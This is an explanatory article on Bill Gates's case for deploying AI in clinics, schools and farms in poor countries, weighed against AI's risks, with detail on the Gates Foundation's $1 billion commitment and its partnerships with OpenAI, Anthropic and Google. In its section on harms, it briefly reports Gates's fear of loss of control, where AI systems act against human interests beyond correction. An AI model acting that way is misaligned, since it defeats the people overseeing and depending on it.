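# Global health and development benefits in Bill Gates's weighing of AI risk

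## Bill Gates, his foundation and the health gap behind his argument

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, a philanthropy that works mainly on disease, farming and schooling in poor countries (those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, meaning below its high-income line). He argues that artificial intelligence could do the most good in those countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, and his foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. He also thinks the technology is dangerous. In April 2023 he spoke against a pause in AI development, doubting that it would work and pointing to "huge benefits", Fortune (2023) reported. In an August 2026 essay quoted by KRDO, he wrote that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI advances worldwide. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to decide how much risk to accept,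 and how fast to go, for the sake of benefits that would go largely to people with very little. Acceptable risk here means the largest chance of a given harm that someone would take in return for a given benefit.

### Gates's position

Gates does not run an AI laboratory and left Microsoft's board in 2020, but he has had a closer view of the industry than most outsiders. According to Fortune (2023), he began working with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2016. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company by July 2023. In 2022 OpenAI's leaders came to his house to show him what would soon become ChatGPT. In a New York Times interview, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he ranked that evening with two other moments when technology stunned him: his first sight of a graphical user interface, in 1980, and the coding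 ability of Anthropic's Claude Code, in 2026.

Gates argues that he is suited to the subject because he knows the technology, no longer has a company's profits to protect, and has spent decades working on inequality through the foundation. He concedes that he may be a flawed messenger, given his wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. A federal court found in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly. The release of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's emails early in 2026 also renewed attention to Gates's dealings with him. Gates answered a House committee's questions for nearly six hours in June, and GeekWire noted that he faces no accusation of wrongdoing.

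The Gates Foundation is also a partner of OpenAI, and in January 2026 the two jointly committed $50 million to AI in African clinics. Gates is therefore speaking partly about his own programme when he argues for AI in poor countries.

### The foundation

The foundation dates from 2000, when it was named after both Bill and Melinda Gates, and Fortune (2025) reported that it has been the world's largest private foundation ever since. Melinda French Gates stepped down as co-chair in June 2024. Chief executive Mark Suzman runs the foundation under the direction of Gates and a governing board.

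By its 25th anniversary, in May 2025, the foundation had paid out $100 billion, according to GeekWire. That month Gates announced that it would spend another $200 billion over 20 years, including nearly all of his own fortune, and then close. Suzman gives the closing date as 31 December 2045 in the Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045*. The press release in allAfrica's *As Global Health Faces Reversal in Progress* (2026) put the annual payout at $9 billion. The plan averages $10 billion a year, so annual payouts would have to grow somewhat.

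At its current rate the foundation will spend about $18 billion in two years, so $1 billion for AI is between 5 and 6 percent of its spending. Suzman's stated priorities are immunisation, nutrition, maternal care, and new tools against malaria and tuberculosis. But the foundation's choices can have effects beyond its own grants. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Gates Foundation CEO says philanthropists are ‘losing the argument’*, pointed to research in the journal BMJ Global Health which concluded that the World Health Organization (WHO) relies more and more on Gates money as governments cut theirs, and that this is skewing its agenda. WHO denies it.

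### Child deaths

Gates wrote in his 2026 annual letter, reprinted in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026), that he was most upset about a rise in deaths of children under five, from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025. The number had been above 10 million in 2000 and had not risen in any year between then and 2025.

Both recent figures come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, which modelled them for the foundation's 2025 Goalkeepers Report, a yearly account of progress on health and poverty. The 2025 figure is a projection based on data up to 17 October that year.

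The Gates Foundation's *2025 Data Sources* (2025) sets out the method. IHME first estimated how far announced aid cuts would lower health spending in each country. It then compared past spending with past results to draw a "frontier", the best outcome attainable at each level of spending. It assumed that each country would remain as efficient, relative to that frontier, as it had been, which let it convert lost money into extra deaths. The rise in deaths is therefore calculated from the cuts, and its accuracy depends on whether the past relationship between spending and survival still holds. Gates wrote in his letter, without qualification, that deaths went up because of "less support from rich countries to poor countries". Suzman, in his own letter a few weeks later, said it was "almost certain" that more children had died, which is closer to what IHME's work supports.

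The United Nations makes a separate, higher estimate. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) put under-five deaths at 4.9 million for 2024, including 2.3 million newborns. Comparing that figure with IHME's 4.8 million for 2025 would suggest a fall that neither body has found. The UN group warns against comparing even its own successive rounds of estimates, because each one brings in new surveys and revised birth figures. The two sources agree that deaths have more than halved since 2000. The UN group also found that the pace of decline has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015, a decade before the recent aid cuts, so the cuts cannot fully explain the stalled progress.

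Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 58 percent of the 2024 deaths and southern Asia for 25 percent. The main causes of death among newborns were complications of premature birth (36 percent) and of labour and delivery (21 percent). After the first month, malaria killed more children than any other single cause. AI software on a health worker's phone might help her spot a dangerous pregnancy or send a feverish child to hospital in time, but it cannot replace a malaria drug or a hospital that is too far away.

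### The fall in health aid

IHME estimated total health aid at $39.1 billion in 2025, the lowest in more than 15 years and less than half the 2021 pandemic peak, according to a report quoted in Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). It expected aid to fall further, to $36.2 billion by 2030. Its estimate of the one-year drop rose from 21 percent in the summer of 2025 to 26.9 percent by December, the figure given in Lichtenberg's *Bill Gates decries ‘significant reversal in child deaths’* (2025). Think Global Health (2025) attributed the 21 percent drop largely to a 67 percent cut in American funding, worth more than $9 billion.

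The American cut alone was about as large as the Gates Foundation's entire annual payout. The foundation cannot replace that money, and Suzman told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have withdrawn.

A second set of numbers comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks its members' aid. Its totals are smaller because it counts only bilateral health aid, which donor governments give directly rather than through bodies such as WHO. That aid was $17.6 billion in 2024, and OECD (2026) projected a fall of 29 to 46 percent by 2026, with major donors planning further cuts until at least 2028. Malaria funding would drop by 60 percent and tuberculosis funding by 57 percent. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which were both facing an Ebola outbreak when the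 OECD published, stood to lose around half of their health aid. According to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), the United Kingdom made the largest cut of 2026, while Japan increased its aid.

IHME also used the child-death model to project future deaths for the foundation. An extra 12.5 million children could die by 2045 if health aid stays 20 percent below its 2024 level, or 16.3 million if it stays 30 percent below. Both projections assume that governments in the affected countries make an average effort to cover the gap. The 2025 drop was already between 20 and 30 percent, and closer to 30.

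In the hopeful scenario, donors restore aid to its 2024 level and countries widely adopt a set of new products, which could save up to 13.2 million children's lives. The expected effect of each product comes from the foundation's own simulations. Nearly all the products are physical, such as bed nets, vaccines, antibodies and drugs. Two of them, an ultrasound device and a set of sensors for monitoring labour, use AI. The list does not include AI that advises health workers or patients. These numbers show the scale of the problem that draws Gates to AI, but they don't estimate how much AI advice would help.

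### Too few health workers

Gates's case for AI relies most on a shortage of health workers. In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, published in January 2026, he put the shortfall in sub-Saharan Africa at nearly 6 million, without saying who estimated it. He thinks even the most aggressive hiring and training could not close the gap in the foreseeable future. His example is Rwanda, which has about one health worker per 1,000 people, where WHO recommends about four. At the current pace, he writes, Rwanda would need 180 years to catch up.

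In the same article he cites a WHO estimate that low-quality care contributes to between 6 and 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. That is more than all the under-five deaths in the world, so it must include many adults and shouldn't be added to the child-death figures. "Contributes to" is also a loose link. Care can be poor because a nurse has forty patients waiting, a guideline is outdated, or the clinic has run out of oxygen. Gates says that overstretched staff only "partly" explain the deaths. He then writes that today's AI "can help save those lives", which is plausible for some of them, but the WHO figure doesn't separate out the deaths that better advice would have prevented. Gates also notes that millions more die without reaching any care. Some of them might benefit from advice on a phone, if they have one.

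Gates describes an example of this gap in the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026). Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Mwulire, Rwanda, goes from home to home and is often the first person families turn to. She has to judge whether a fever is safe to treat at home or a child needs a hospital, often without quick access to tests or a doctor. Medical researchers would call software that advised her as she made these decisions "clinical decision support".

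### Harms, and two different speeds

Gates weighs these benefits against several harms. In his August 2026 essay, which a blog abridged under the title *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he expects many jobs to disappear for good. He fears cyberattacks, because attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix weaknesses, and bioterrorism, in which a small group uses AI to design a pathogen. He thinks AI companions that never get angry or push back could stunt children's social development. He also fears loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests in ways people can no longer correct. He used to think that danger was "many years from now" but told GeekWire he is no longer sure. At its worst, loss of control would be an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

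Much of the disagreement over Gates's position depends on the difference between development and deployment, which people often confuse. Development means building more capable models, and deployment means putting existing models to use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a slowdown is any agreed measure that reduces the pace of their development, including a full pause.

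A person can consistently want slow AI development and fast deployment. The fear of losing control is mostly about models more capable than today's, whereas a clinic in Kigali can use a model that already exists. If every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, the clinic could keep using the old one, and engineers could keep adapting it to Rwanda's language and treatment guidelines. In the August essay, Gates wishes the world could have the benefits quickly and put off the problems as long as possible, and he complains that both are arriving together.

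Deploying current models and developing new ones are hard to separate fully. Deployment does harm by itself, since a company can replace its call-centre staff with an existing model and a child can grow attached to an existing chatbot. Sales of today's models also help pay for the next ones, and some of the benefits may depend on further development. In his January letter Gates wrote of AI medical advice that "we aren't quite there yet", since developers still had to make it more reliable and give doctors and nurses a proper way to check and override it. Letting staff check and override the advice is ordinary product work on existing models, but making it more reliable may require better models. The more the benefits depend on future models, the more people in poor countries would lose from a slowdown.

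Gates proposes a tax on robots and on tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models, to discourage employers from replacing people. The tax would spare uses such as making medicine and education cheaper. He would also keep some jobs for humans even where machines could do them. He expects job losses to reach rich countries first, and he expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries. He therefore wants AI deployed more slowly where it would replace workers and faster where clinics or schools cannot find staff.

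## Gates's case for AI in clinics, classrooms and fields

Gates dates his enthusiasm for AI to 2022. That summer he challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students, and he expected this to take two or three years. In his March 2023 essay, *The Age of AI has Begun*, he recalled that OpenAI returned in September with a model that answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and that an outside expert gave it the highest possible score. The group then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given.

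That essay already contains most of the argument Gates has made since. He wrote that global health and education are two areas with great need and too few workers. A model that answers questions well should therefore be more useful in a district with no doctor than in a city with hundreds, though passing an exam is very different from treating a child. He found it hard to imagine a better use of AI than saving the lives of children, most of all in poor countries.

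### Health: from the phone to the clinic

In 2023 Gates expected AI to let patients do basic triage (sorting cases by urgency) themselves and decide whether to seek treatment. Without that help, a parent whose child has a fever may keep the child at home with malaria, or lose a day's work travelling to a clinic over a cold. At the Doha Forum in December 2025, he described a free virtual doctor, available by phone, that would remember each patient's history, according to TRT World's *'AI will transform creativity, education, and healthcare,' Bill Gates tells Doha Forum* (2025).

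In 2023, Gates said that for poor countries, developers would have to train such a tool on different diseases, make it work in different languages, and allow for patients who live very far from a clinic or can't afford to stop working when they are ill. In the January 2026 letter that Pringle reprinted, he said the foundation was making sure in its pilots that even relatively uncommon African languages got full support.

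The next step is to help the health worker. In the Gates Foundation's 2026 Goalkeepers Report, Gates wrote that a phone could help her recognise a dangerous pattern, know when to refer a patient, and anticipate which medicines she will need before they run out. His letter of December 2023, *The road ahead reaches a turning point in 2024*, has more concrete examples from researchers he had met or followed:

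- In India, a team at ARMMAN was building a language model to assist health workers with high-risk pregnancies. It works in English and Telugu and adjusts its answers to the user, who might be a new nurse or a midwife with decades of experience.
- In Pakistan, where many people have no written medical history, Maryam Mustafa's team was working on an app that asks a maternal health worker questions aloud in Urdu and fills in a standard record from the replies. The team chose voice because people there commonly send voice notes instead of typing.
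- In Ghana, Nana Kofi Quakyi of the Aurum Institute was developing a tool that would check local guidelines and data on drug resistance, then suggest an antibiotic, a dose and a duration.

Gates warned that most of these projects were at an early stage and that some might not work at all.

AI could also save health workers time, which would let nurses see more patients. Gates noted in January 2026 that it already transcribes visits and handles some of the paperwork in richer countries, and he expects the effect to be greater where staff are scarcer. A third use is across a whole health system. Rwanda opened a National Health Intelligence Centre in April 2025, which uses real-time data and AI to improve services, according to allAfrica. Gates sees it as a way to use limited resources as wisely as possible.

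He also expects AI to speed up the search for new drugs, and the foundation wants researchers to use it on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Drug discovery would probably gain more from more capable models than his other health examples, such as a record-keeping app in Urdu, which can run on a much less capable model.

In 2023 Gates accepted that medical AI would make mistakes and needs careful testing and proper regulation, and that health care would therefore adopt it more slowly than other fields. But he added that humans make mistakes too, and that having no medical care is also a problem. Much of his case depends on comparing AI with these alternatives. Software that gives worse advice than a trained nurse may still be better than no adviser, so it could help in one village and do harm in another where it displaces a competent person. People without a clinic usually still ask relatives,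 healers and drug sellers for help, so a fair test would compare the software with whatever people do now.

### Rwanda's 180 years

Rwanda is Gates's main example of why hiring can't solve the shortage of health workers. He says the country would need 180 years at its current pace to reach the staffing level WHO recommends.

Rwanda has 1,000 workers for every million people and would need 4,000. Closing that gap in 180 years means adding about 17 workers a year for every million people, on top of any needed to keep up with population growth. At ten times that rate, it would still take 18 years.

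At that pace, even a moderate saving of time would help a lot. If, for illustration, software for notes, records and routine questions saved each worker a quarter of her time, she could see a third more patients. Rwanda would need 20 years of hiring at the current rate to add that much capacity.

Software could not fill the whole gap, though, because each worker would have to do the work of four, and much of that work is physical, like delivering babies and giving injections. Gates himself wrote that the tools in Horizon1000, the foundation's clinic programme with OpenAI, would support health workers, not replace them.

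The 180-year figure also assumes that nothing changes, but a government with more money could hire faster. Gates points out that even with few staff, Rwanda has seen child and maternal deaths each fall by more than 80 percent since the early 2000s. He takes this as evidence that a strong health system can get extraordinary results from limited resources, which is a good reason to try AI tools in Rwanda first. The decline also suggests that child survival depends on more than the number of health workers.

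### Education: a tutor that holds back the answer

Gates concedes that computers have disappointed in schools. In 2023 he wrote that educational games and sites like Wikipedia had not had a meaningful effect on any measure of students' achievement. He thought AI would finally change how people teach and learn within five to ten years.

Gates expects a different result because the software would adapt to each pupil. It would measure what she understands, detect when she is losing interest, change the material and give feedback at once. A teacher with a large class can't do this for every child. The teacher would also see more clearly where the class is struggling and have more time for small groups. In 2023 he wrote that learning would still depend on great relationships between students and teachers.

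Gates says more about how the tutor should behave in his August 2026 essay, long extracts of which the Italian newspaper Il Foglio published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). When a pupil first meets an idea, the tutor explains it fully and offers both questions and answers. Later, when it checks what she has learned, it withholds the answer and helps her work it out. The aim is to preserve what researchers call "productive struggle", the mental effort that builds understanding.

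The same essay cites a preliminary study that linked heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking, especially among young people. Gates worries that AI, which lets people learn more than ever, could lead many of them to learn less. So his claim is about tutors designed for teaching, and an ordinary chatbot that does a pupil's homework on request could have the opposite effect.

Two examples show what Gates hopes for in poorer countries. In Nairobi, Tonee Ndungu's team has been developing Somanasi ("learn together" in Swahili), a tutor that follows the Kenyan curriculum. In India, Wadhwani AI and the Gates Foundation developed a tool that assesses a child's reading for five paise, less than a tenth of a US cent, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Ankur Vora*, a summary of a speech by one of the foundation's executives. At that price a school could afford to find out which children are behind,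 though it would still need someone to teach them to read.

Gates's experience of AI in classrooms is largely American. His 2023 essay dwelt on falling maths achievement in the United States, and in January 2026 he wrote that he had seen personalised learning in New Jersey and that it would be "game changing as we scale it for the world". Conditions are different in schools without reliable electricity or with one device for thirty pupils. He did write in 2023 that the digital divide would need attention so that poorer students are not left behind.

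### Farming: where he expects the quickest results

Gates sees "the fastest impact of AI in low-income countries" in agriculture, which he says surprises many people. In August 2026 he wrote that farmers in most of these countries get no reliable weather forecasts and no reliable advice on which seeds to plant, how to protect crops and livestock from disease, or how to improve their soil. He thinks AI will soon give them better advice on all of this than even the richest farmers get today, and that their output will rise substantially. His January letter also included crop prices among these topics.

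The foundation's favourite example is Y.S. Annapurna, who grows bananas on half an acre in Andhra Pradesh, India. She photographs a damaged leaf with her phone and an app diagnoses the problem, according to the Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026). The Digital Watch summary adds that the app helped arrange precise treatment by drone within 48 hours. For farmers without a smartphone, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

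Gates attributes the speed to how little advice these farmers now get. Lighter regulation is probably another reason, judging from his 2023 remark on the subject. An AI medical adviser has to satisfy regulators and doctors before it reaches many patients, while an app that recommends a maize variety usually doesn't. Farm tools can therefore launch sooner, but bad advice could also reach many fields before anyone measures the results.

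The comparison with rich farmers also leaves out the limits of advice. A smallholder may know which seed would do best but be unable to buy it, and Annapurna's diagnosis was useful because someone had a drone. Rich farmers will have AI too, so a poor farmer could grow more food without catching up with them, though for a hungry family the extra food matters more. Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* reports that the foundation is putting only 10 percent of the money into agriculture, against 40 percent each for health and education, which is a little odd given how fast Gates expects results.

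### Companies build first for customers who can pay

In 2023 Gates wrote that market forces won't naturally produce AI products that help the poorest, and that "the opposite is more likely". Adapting a model to malaria and Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, takes work, just as adapting one to heart disease and German does, but the German version would earn far more, so a company guided by revenue would build it first.

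In the Goalkeepers Report, he describes this as the same market failure the foundation was created to address, in which people with the greatest needs have the least power over where investment goes. He thinks it will happen much faster with AI. The Korea Times' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality, pledges $1 bil. for access* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the technology "arrives first for people who already have the most", who can use it to get further ahead. One sign of the imbalance is that English text made up over nine tenths of what developers trained the first large language models on.

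But unlike most products, software costs very little to copy, so a company can offer a chatbot in Kigali on the day it launches in California, provided people there have an internet connection. In his December 2023 letter, Gates guessed that significant use of AI by the general population was 18 to 24 months away in high-income countries and about three years away in African countries, a lag of 12 to 18 months. He called this much shorter than the lags with other innovations, and wrote that with smart investments AI could "reduce or even eliminate the lag time" between rich and poor countries.

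So the market argument is stronger for specialised tools than for general chatbots. Companies have a reason to put a general model on every phone they can reach, but much less reason to check its advice against Rwanda's treatment guidelines or to connect people who are offline. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Don't let AI become newest digital divide*, which quoted Gates's letter, put the number of people without internet access at 2.7 billion.

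### How late new vaccines have reached poor countries

Gates's second premise is that poorer countries have historically waited longer for new technologies. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody should have to "wait decades" for a new technology because they live in a poorer country. This delay is well documented for vaccines.

Hib is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis in young children. The United States licensed a vaccine against it in 1985. Finland added the vaccine to its national programme in 1986, and the United States did so in 1987. By 2004 at least 90 percent of high-income countries had introduced it, according to *Long Term Impact of Conjugate Vaccines on Haemophilus influenzae Meningitis*. Only 26 percent of African countries had introduced it by 2005, according to *Strengthening the Expanded Programme on Immunization in Africa*.

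The Center for Global Development estimated that 4.5 million unvaccinated children died of Hib diseases over about a decade, during which the vaccine was too expensive for most low-income countries. A vaccination programme would not have saved all of them, because no programme reaches every child, but the delay clearly caused an enormous number of deaths. It was also fairly typical, as the Center put the usual delay for vaccines developed for rich markets at 10 to 15 years or more. *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* found that, for several vaccines, even the first low-income countries to adopt them started 8 to 10 years after they became available.

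Price explains only part of this. From 2000 Gavi, a partnership that helps poor countries get vaccines and includes the Gates Foundation, offered Hib vaccine free to eligible countries, but five years later most of Africa still wasn't using it. Many health ministries didn't know how much Hib disease their countries had, because the bacterium is hard to grow in a laboratory and patients had often taken antibiotics before anyone drew a sample. In 2006 WHO recommended the vaccine for all countries, so they could apply to Gavi without local data on the disease. A free AI tool could run into a similar problem if nobody has shown a ministry that it works on local patients.

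Bill and Melinda Gates (2015) said at the World Economic Forum that the time vaccines took to reach Africa from the US and UK had fallen from 20 or 25 years to between one and three. Rethink Priorities' *Vaccine delivery* concluded that Gavi appears to have largely solved the affordability problem for the countries it supports.

By 2021, 71 percent of low-income countries had yet to introduce the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, compared with 12 percent of high-income countries, according to *Status of New Vaccine Introduction*. Low-income countries were ahead on the vaccine for rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, with 25 percent yet to introduce it, compared with 49 percent of high-income countries.

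A meningitis A vaccine that its developers designed for Africa from the start had one of the quickest introductions. A manufacturer in India produced it for less than 50 cents a dose, and six of the 25 countries at risk were using it within two years of its licence. Gates wants AI to follow this model. The vaccine's introduction also shows that donors have already changed his "normal course" of events, at least for some products.

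### The speech at Butaro

Gates made the argument most forcefully on 22 July 2026 at the University of Global Health Equity in Butaro, Rwanda, at an event honouring his late friend Paul Farmer. Farmer was a physician who co-founded the charity Partners In Health and spent much of his career bringing good medical care to poor countries. According to allAfrica, Gates said that if things take their normal course, AI "will be in the rich countries" because of the profit motive, what customers can pay, and the data centres, and that this "would be a great injustice".

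Gates reasons that Africa has the most overloaded health workforce in the world, so tools that help health workers make decisions would save many lives there. If those tools reach rich countries first, it will be because those countries can pay, and people will die needlessly in the meantime. He quoted Farmer's belief that "where you live should never determine if you live". On this view, delay does harm, and a government or company that holds back a working tool bears some responsibility for that harm, even if it only meant to be careful.

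Gates has also asked for more over time. In December 2023 he hoped to shorten or eliminate the lag. In January 2026 he wanted AI medical advice to arrive in the countries that need it most "at the same time it is available elsewhere". According to KT Press' *In Rwanda, Bill Gates Makes Case for an African Health Revolution* (2026), he said at Butaro that if the technology can save lives anywhere, it should go first where the need is greatest.

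A country that adopts an AI adviser before others takes more risk than one that adopts it at the same time. Hib vaccine had already been licensed and used for years in rich countries while African countries waited for it, so the harm from the delay was clear. The first country to get an AI adviser has no such record to rely on, and a late start is unjust only if the tool works. Gates's 2023 condition that AI be tested carefully is therefore especially important here. His argument at Butaro was entirely about deployment and doesn't require anyone to train new models faster.

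### The 2026 Goalkeepers Report

The foundation published the fullest statement of the case, *AI, Equity, and the Choice We Can't Delay*, in September 2026. Gates had described the dangers of AI in his essay a month earlier. In the report, he calls those risks real, refers readers to the essay, and discusses the benefits, which he thinks people often overlook.

The report starts from projections of global inequality in 2045, which Spider's Web's *Bill Gates kładzie na stół miliard dolarów* (2026) summarised. People in sub-Saharan Africa would still get three fewer years of schooling on average than people in high-income countries. About 900 million people would live in extreme poverty, and more than 3 million children a year would die of diseases that medicine can already prevent. Those deaths are the hardest problem for Gates's argument, since AI could help a health worker find children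 who missed a vaccine dose, but she would still need vaccines to give them.

The foundation sets three conditions for AI to narrow these gaps. The tools have to work in every language people speak. Developers have to build them with local data and expertise, while countries and communities decide how to manage and protect that data. And doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers need affordable access, along with the training to judge and adapt the tools. The Hib story supports the second condition, because the lack of local data held that vaccine back even after it was free.

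The foundation also thinks decisions made in the next 12 to 18 months, a period ending between September 2027 and March 2028, could determine whether the benefits reach people everywhere or stay with those who already have the most. In its summary of the report, it doesn't explain why the period should be that short. Early choices about data and design can be hard to undo, and clinics that adopt a poor tool may be stuck with it for years. But a speech dataset not collected by 2028 could still be collected in 2029, and how many lives would be lost to that year's delay depends on how well the tools work.

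## What the Gates Foundation pays for

Since 2023 the Gates Foundation has gone from making small grants for AI experiments to planning to spend about $500 million a year on AI. Much of the money will pay to adapt AI to clinics, schools and farms, and to collect data in languages that current models handle badly. A much smaller amount pays for studies of whether the tools work.

### From small grants to $1 billion

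By 2023 the foundation had paid for dozens of uses of machine learning in health and development, Suzman writes in *The first principles guiding our work with AI*. In March 2023 it set up an internal AI task force. It then asked researchers in poor countries to propose uses for large language models, the type of software behind ChatGPT. The proposals competed for small research grants through the foundation's Grand Challenges programme.

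Devex reported that more than 1,300 proposals arrived from nearly 50 countries by the June deadline, for a budget of $3 million. In August the Gates Foundation (2023) announced nearly 50 winners, fewer than 4 percent of the proposals. The budget grew to $5 million, with up to $100,000 for each project. A grant of that size can pay a small team to build a prototype and try it with some users, but not to run it across a country's clinics.

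In 2025 the foundation began funding an "AI scaling hub" in Rwanda, with up to $7.5 million over three years, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). Devex's report on the hub included the question that motivated it: "Many countries have done pilots, but what happens?"

The foundation's AI funding has grown very fast, but comparing the $5 million of 2023 with the $1 billion of 2026 exaggerates the growth because it leaves out a larger early commitment. At the UN climate conference in 2023, the foundation and the United Arab Emirates each put $100 million into AIM for Scale, a partnership on farming innovation, Suzman said in The National's *Gates Foundation praises UAE's AI approach and agricultural tech ambition* (2026). AIM for Scale is not purely an AI programme, but it has helped India send AI-powered weather forecasts to 38 million farmers,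 according to the Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity*. None of the newer partnerships has yet reported reaching nearly as many people. By January 2026 a single grant could be about as large as the whole first round. Heritable Agriculture, a company that began inside Google's X laboratory, received $4.98 million to develop climate-resilient crops with AI, according to NextBillion's *Heritable Agriculture Secures $5 Million Grant for AI-Driven Crop Resilience in Africa* (2026).

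### How the $1 billion divides

Hindustan Times set out what each share of the September 2026 commitment will buy:

- **Education, 40 percent (about $400 million):** AI tutoring, and tools for teachers in the United States and abroad.
- **Health, 40 percent (about $400 million):** diagnostics, clinical decision support for frontline workers, tools for maternal and newborn care, and the discovery of drugs and vaccines.
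- **Agriculture, 10 percent (about $100 million):** advice for smallholders that takes account of their own soil, weather and crops.
- **Digital foundations, 10 percent (about $100 million):** mainly datasets in languages that AI tools do not yet understand.

Some of this money will not go to poor countries, because the education share also covers American classrooms. If, for example, half of that share were spent in the United States, a fifth of the whole commitment would go to a rich country. Some American pupils also need help, but Gates's argument about places with no doctor or teacher applies much less to them.

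The health share covers both AI for delivering care and AI for discovering drugs. Software that helps a nurse decide whether to refer a patient could reach clinics within a year or two. A drug discovered with AI still has to go through years of trials, so little of the spending on drug discovery can save lives before 2028. At the World Economic Forum in January, Gates called the use of AI in delivering care "even more important" than its use in discovering drugs, according to Observer.

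Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) reported in *How the Gates Foundation’s CEO plans to shape its last 20 years* that AI will take only 5 to 6 percent of the foundation's budget, which is at a record level in 2026. The rest will go mostly to vaccines, drugs, nutrition and other work that predates the AI boom. Suzman told Bishop that he expects the AI figure to grow. He conceded that it is small compared with what technology companies invest in their commercial products, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian summary of an Associated Press story.

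That percentage is only a rough guide, because some grants fit more than one category. A grant to breed hardier maize with machine learning, for example, could count as AI or as agriculture. Gates has also pledged that "all of our work" will take full advantage of AI, and if the foundation does that, AI spending will become harder to separate from the rest each year.

Farmers will probably get more AI from the foundation than agriculture's 10 percent share suggests. That share comes to only about $50 million a year, but the foundation committed $1.4 billion to smallholder farmers for 2026 to 2029, or about $350 million a year, and that package includes AI weather forecasting (Gates Foundation, 2025).

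### The deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In 2026 the foundation made large agreements with three AI companies. Observer's overview from October gives the main terms:

| | OpenAI (Horizon1000) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 (expansion) |
| Money | $50 million | $200 million over four years | $100 million in combined funding |
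| Form | Funding, technology and support | Grants, credits for using Anthropic's Claude models, and technical support | Funding, plus technical support |
| Target | 1,000 African clinics and nearby communities by 2028 | Projects in health, life sciences, education and economic mobility | 200 million smallholder farmers in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia |
| Stage | Pilot in Rwanda | Projects described as plans | Rollouts of farm data under way |

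These sums cannot simply be added to the $1 billion or subtracted from it, because they cover different periods and include the companies' contributions.

Horizon1000 has the clearest target. Its tools will help health workers find medical guidance and spend less time on paperwork. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, told Devex that the project would also support the country's more than 60,000 community health workers. If all the money went to the 1,000 clinics, each would get $50,000 to cover software, training, support and perhaps devices.

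When the programme began, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) listed several reasons for doubt. Many clinics lack reliable electricity and internet connections. Earlier technology projects in poor countries have struggled once the first funding ran out, and AI has running costs that overstretched health systems may not be able to pay.

Nine months after the launch, Observer still described the programme as starting with a pilot in Rwanda. Suzman said in September that it would soon expand to other African countries. The programme therefore probably has yet to reach most of its 1,000 clinics, with about two years left.

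**The Anthropic partnership** is the largest in dollars, but not all of it is cash. The foundation provides grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic provides credits and technical staff time, according to a Quartz report quoted by Currier (2026). Planned projects would help researchers interpret vaccine and public-health data, show teachers where pupils are falling behind, and give farmers advice in their own languages. In October, five months after the announcement, Observer described all of these projects in the future tense and reported no results.

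Credits are worth less to a health ministry than the same amount in cash, because the ministry can spend cash on nurses, phones or a rival's software but can use Claude credits only on Claude. Anthropic also sets the price of its credits, and serving a request probably costs it less than it charges, so the company's contribution may be smaller than the headline figure. When the credits run out, a school system that has built its tutoring on Claude will have to pay, switch models or stop. Credits still make sense for a trial, when nobody yet knows whether the tool is worth paying for.

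**The Google partnership** aims to reach by far the most people. On 18 September the two organisations raised its target from 50 million farmers to 200 million, according to Benin Web TV's *Google et Gates consacrent 100 millions $ à l’IA* (2026). The partnership mostly produces information that many farmers can share. Google's models use satellite images to map the boundaries of small, irregular plots, identify the crops and detect when farmers sow and harvest. The partners also plan to feed AI forecasts into TomorrowNow, a climate platform the foundation supports, and to pay for research on crops that resist drought, heat and disease.

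The $100 million works out at 50 cents for each farmer in the target. That could be enough for maps and forecasts, which cost little more for a million users than for a thousand, but not for much personal help. Governments, farm businesses and financial services will also use the plot data directly, so the value of meeting the target depends heavily on what counts as reaching a farmer. A weekly rain forecast on her phone could change when she plants, while a lender's better map of her field might make no difference to her.

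Rollouts of the plot data were under way in Kenya, Uganda, Ghana, Rwanda, Zambia and Nigeria when the partners announced the new target. They had published no breakdown of the 200 million by country.

A state government platform in Gujarat, India, that uses Google's farm models sent more than 900 million text messages to over 600,000 farmers in a year, according to The New Indian Express' *Google expands AI initiatives in agriculture, education and small businesses*. This work is not credited to the Gates partnership, but it gives some idea of how far the partnership has to go, since 600,000 farmers is 0.3 percent of its target. Each farmer received an average of about 1,500 messages, or four a day, and farmers may stop reading them at that rate.

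### Language data

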